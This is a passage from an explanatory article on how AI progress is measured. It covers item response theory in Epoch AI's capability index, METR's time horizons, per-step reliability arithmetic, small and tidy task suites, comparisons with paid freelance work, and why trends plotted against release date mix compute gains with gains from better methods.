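- If the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, model 1 has an ability of 0, because a score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty.
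- Model 2's 95% puts it 2.9 units above the old benchmark.
- Its 12% puts it 2.0 units below the new benchmark, which therefore has a difficulty of 4.9.
- Model 3 has an ability of 4.9, and should score about 99% on the old benchmark.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving *a* leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets both the zero and the unit by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-5 had a score of 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

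*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method as item response theory with the time a task takes humans in place of an estimated difficulty. This gives METR's scale a unit that people understand, but it requires timing people on each task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate instead.

### Item response theory in scaling laws

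In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong and colleagues found that a model's ability θ rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute C, θ = a log C + b. A benchmark score is then the average of σ(d(θ − z)) over the questions, each with its own difficulty z and steepness d. The shape of a benchmark's scaling curve therefore follows from its mix of questions.

They tested this on the DataDecide models. Using the models trained on five of the 25 text collections, they estimated the difficulty of 37,682 questions. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark, then predicted which of two collections would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. As inputs, they used the probabilities that the models gave to the right answers.

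On MMLU and both parts of ARC, this method worked about as well as an ordinary two-step forecast from the same probabilities. It worked better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to how similar in difficulty the questions in those three benchmarks are, which means each answer gives little information about a model's ability.

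An ability estimated on ARC Easy also predicted the scaling curve on ARC Challenge, so the method can extend a forecast to harder questions. But it needs other models' answers to estimate how difficult those questions are, so it can't forecast scores on a new benchmark that no model has been tested on.

### Step accuracy and the length of tasks

A simple calculation can explain how time horizons grow exponentially while many benchmark scores level off. If a task needs n steps in a row and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ, as in the formula for GPT-3's arithmetic. This chance is 50% when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

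| Chance that a step succeeds | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) | 99% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the score on a one-step test, but makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is. They tested models on long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge, only looking up numbers in a provided list and keeping a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

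They also found that p is not constant. Models made mistakes more often as a task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. The formula can also underestimate success on long tasks, since an agent that notices a failed test can go back and repair its code. The formula explains why horizons are so sensitive to reliability, but it doesn't predict any particular model's horizon.

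The next table shows an invented model series that halves its error rate per step every year.

| Year | One-step test | 100-step test | 50% horizon (steps) | Logarithm of the horizon (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 13% | 34 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 99% | 37% | 69 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 99.75% | 78% | 277 | 8.1 |

The four columns of results describe the same models but show different patterns of progress. Progress slows in the first column, rises quickly and then begins to level off in the second, accelerates in the third, and continues at a constant rate in the fourth. A claim that AI progress is exponential, or that it has hit a wall, may therefore reflect only the choice of column.

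### Half the time, most of the time, every time

An agent that fails half of its tasks is useful when its results are easy to check, but much less useful otherwise. METR therefore also publishes 80% horizons. In its original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If the error rate per step were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes.

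The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. It hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also determine the result, since a model that fails one task in 50 because of a broken grader can never show 99% reliability. Even the 80% horizons depend on the statistical model used to estimate them. In a research note on that model's assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% higher, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

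*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question. Misreading images caused 73% of the errors, so a single average can hide a much weaker skill. Kelly and colleagues built the set from questions that some model had already failed, so it is not a typical sample of easy questions. But a long task may need any of these skills, and the weakest one can limit the length of task a model can complete.

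### Few tasks, and unusually tidy ones

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions about the leading models of 2025 from only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to four. The fitted curve can't follow such a sharp drop, so it crossed 50% at 59 minutes, even though the model usually succeeded on the one-to-two-hour tasks. With so few tasks, a developer could also raise a model's horizon by training it on similar ones.

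METR has since enlarged the suite twice. The first enlargement raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but only five of these had times from human attempts. The mix of task lengths also affects the results. When METR left out tasks longer than eight hours, 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, which is small compared with the confidence intervals.

Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people who set the human times had no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less time. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though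 the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

The time humans take to complete a task may not be a suitable scale in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well overall.

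### Equal steps on the scale

The time horizon rose by about seven hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the total gain across all earlier models. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Opus 4.5. The logarithmic reading is easier to believe, but it too assumes that every doubling is an equal amount of progress.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's straight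 line, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They warn that there may be more flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where they had no tasks.

Plotting each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, on a rescaled axis, produced a chart that looked almost the same as METR's. So the exponential growth in METR's horizons and a roughly straight line in a score like the ECI can be the same finding shown on different scales.

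The gaps between models' ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve in the index's formula. Another curve that rises from 0 to 1 could fit the benchmark scores about as well and give somewhat different gaps. The order of the models would hardly change, so the index is good evidence that one model is better than another across many tests, but weaker evidence of how much better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison is meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement at 160 as at 140.

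### Two measures that speed up together

Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons speeds up in 2024, but the two may not independently confirm each other, because both rely on the same kind of curve and join easy older tests to harder newer ones. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones take many steps. In the table above, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% adds one point to the score on the one-step test and 23 points on the 100-step test. If one curve is fitted to both kinds of task, steady progress can seem to accelerate as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

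The ECI could have a similar problem, because many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and long reasoning appeared in 2024, just as developers began to train models to reason at length. The ECI's formula gives each benchmark its own steepness, which should correct for this if all benchmarks follow the same basic curve. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in a group of maths benchmarks, but none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The speed-up may well be real, since a new training method arrived at the same time, but the two charts are not independent evidence for it.

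### Paid work as a check

The Remote Labor Index avoids most of these statistical questions. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, video and architecture. People judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

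This is strong evidence that the progress extends beyond tests with automatic grading. It also shows that the length of a horizon measured on one set of tasks transfers poorly to another. Half of the projects took the freelancers 11.5 hours or less, so a model with a horizon of a work week on these projects should complete well over half of them. GPT-6 Astra completed about a fifth.

Other comparisons with real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the institute's standard for an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*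 (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons calculated from ECI scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting ECI scores to horizons, since METR had not measured those horizons. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons double every 3.6 months, those for real work of this kind would be a year and a half behind the calculated ones.

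### Trends in time and laws in compute

METR and Epoch AI plot their results against release dates, which they don't use to calculate horizons or ability scores. The resulting trends reflect the combined effects of more compute, better training methods, more post-training and more reasoning at the time of use. A scaling law such as the one Truong and colleagues fitted holds only for a fixed recipe.

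The difference matters as soon as one of these causes changes. Suppose that an ability score has risen by 11 points a year while training compute quadrupled each year. Two invented explanations fit this equally well:

| | Mostly methods | Mostly compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from ten times the compute | 10 points | 15 points |
| Gain from better methods per year | 5 points | 2 points |
| Total per year if compute quadruples | 11 points | 11 points |
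| Total per year if compute only doubles | 8 points | 6.5 points |

The chart of scores by date is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much progress would slow if developers ran short of money or electricity. Separating the two causes requires a series of models trained with the same recipe at different scales, and the companies whose models have the longest time horizons rarely publish such a series.
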